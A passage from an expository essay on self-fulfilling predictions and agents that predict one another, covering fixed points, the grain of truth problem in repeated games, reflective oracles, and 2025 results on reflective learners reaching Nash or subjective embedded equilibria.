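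This offers a way around the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills. "I will take the five" and "I will take the ten" are both fixed points, and the instrumental rule picks the second. The agent never has to divide by zero, because its map covers beliefs it does not adopt. But the agent needs a way to get that map, and Demski thinks this is the problem for the theory.

The agent observes events rather than probabilities, and only under the belief it has adopted. Suppose the true map for the bank is the one above, but the agent also considers a false one, in which the probability of a run is halfway between the forecast and 90%. If the agent gives the two maps equal weight, their mixture has a single fixed point, at 90%. Both maps give the same probability there, so experience can't count against the false one. The agent keeps forecasting 90%, which is accurate, and never learns that a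 forecast of 10% would have been accurate too.

Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn the attractive fixed points. When its belief is slightly off from an attractive point, the outcome is even closer to that point than the belief was, which rewards hypotheses that pushed the belief in that direction. Near a repulsive point, the outcome is farther away than the belief, which rewards hypotheses that pushed the belief away. This is disappointing if the attractive points are terrible and the repulsive ones are good. He imagines a news network that reports honest forecasts of bank runs and finds that there are always about 5% more than it predicted, so its forecasts keep rising. The network could cut its figures by 10% to push the other way, but they would no longer be its real probabilities, and viewers who noticed might add the 10% back.

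A later reviewer of the essay is more hopeful. The reviewer describes an agent watching two devices, one that follows the agent's beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin, and argues that the agent can learn which is which if it keeps to attractive fixed points. The reviewer sees no serious problem with that restriction. This seems reasonable for a robot and its motors, since an engineer can wire the motors to make the useful beliefs attractive, but nobody can control how the bank's depositors respond in the same way.

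### Agents that predict one another

Prediction becomes harder when an agent is trying to predict another agent that is predicting it. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They can't both predict correctly by some other method either, because whichever player expected to lose would change its choice.

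An agent can escape the regress by assuming that the other reasons less deeply, as in the interactive planning models with a lowest level, but then it can't accurately model an equal. Game theorists usually assume an equilibrium instead, without explaining how the players would come to expect it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer partly explained how they could. In their model, players meet repeatedly, start with probabilities over one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always act in their own best interest. If each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, they learn to predict one another and end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this small probability a *grain of truth*.

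The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the set the others are using. Small sets with this property are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains every strategy that cooperates until some chosen round, or forever, but switches permanently to defection as soon as anyone defects. If a player expects the other to use a strategy from this set, the set also contains a best response.

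Enlarging the set of strategies that players consider tends to create new best strategies outside it. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if player 1's best strategy is missing from the list that player 2 considers, one can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's best strategy in turn. The theory needs a set that is a kind of fixed point, already rich enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about it.

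### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues stopped the regress with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. Programs can query it about other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each query has the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle always answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

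The last clause makes the device possible. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability a random answer is allowed. The program has the same structure as the contrary colleague, whose behaviour jumped at 50%. Randomising at the threshold fills in the jump, so the graph again has to cross the diagonal.

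Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists and show how an agent could use it to choose between two acts. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of act 1 − utility of act 0 + 1) / 2,

with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This probability is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above ½ and acts on the answer. It never has to simulate the other players.

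In Matching Pennies, suppose the second player chooses heads with probability *q*, and let heads be act 1. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so heads is worth *q* to the first player and tails is worth 1 − *q*. The formula reduces to *q*, so the first player plays heads if *q* is above ½ and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse with the first player's probability of heads. The only probabilities consistent with both rules are ½ and ½, so both questions are exactly at the threshold and the oracle answers each at random. Each player therefore plays heads with probability ½, the standard game-theoretic solution, though neither set out to randomise.

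More generally, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly in this sense. When a game has several equilibria, there is a reflective oracle for each, so the oracle's answers both predict and determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### The results of 2025

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large set of strategies. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of players with any reasonable prior over the set. A 2016 version of the work reached a related result for a different kind of learner but did not correctly prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's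 own problem.

In a repeated game with known rules, players who reason this way eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. If the players don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, ordinary Bayesian reasoning may make them too cautious to explore. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to the player's current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. As play continues, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best response approaches 1.

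These results seem to conflict with several published proofs that no such set exists, but the new set violates an assumption of one of them, John Nachbar's. His proof assumes, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that makes only choices the randomised one might make. One strategy in the new set has no such counterpart. It goes through a list of all programs, one per round, uses the oracle to predict what that program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each of them must at some point make a choice that this strategy would never make.

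Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if a small random amount is added to each payoff, the players will almost never be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they will stop randomising and become exploitable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. Also, some programs run forever without giving an output, and the probabilities the oracle assigns to them can be chosen to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

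A suitable oracle is also *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. But the program doesn't indicate how accurate its current guess is, so nobody could use it to make a decision by a deadline. This is still much better than the original existence proof, which gave no method of approximation.

Meulemans and colleagues study self-predicting agents whose predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs that could describe a universe containing the agent. Unlike the earlier oracle, their *reflective universal inductor* answers questions about this mixture itself, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above *p* after a certain history. The programs in the mixture can consult the same oracle, so some of them describe universes containing many agents that use this predictor. Meulemans and colleagues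 prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, and that the predictor becomes accurate in any universe that one of these programs describes.

This version removes the freedom to assign probabilities to programs that never give an output, which they regard as a flaw in reflective oracles. But all agents must start from the same prior, and each can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning. It is also unclear whether a given prior determines only one reflective universal inductor.

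The two theories lead similar agents to different behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues' players treat the others' strategies as independent of their own and end up near a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues' agents may treat their own choices as evidence about agents like themselves. They converge on a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. Two exact copies can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

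Both theories depend on the agents sharing an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Without a shared oracle, the agents would face the same problem as Lewis's sender and receiver, because each of the two codes corresponds to a different reflective oracle. If the sender's oracle matched one code and the reader's matched the other, both would be certain of the meaning, but the reader would pick up the faulty drill.
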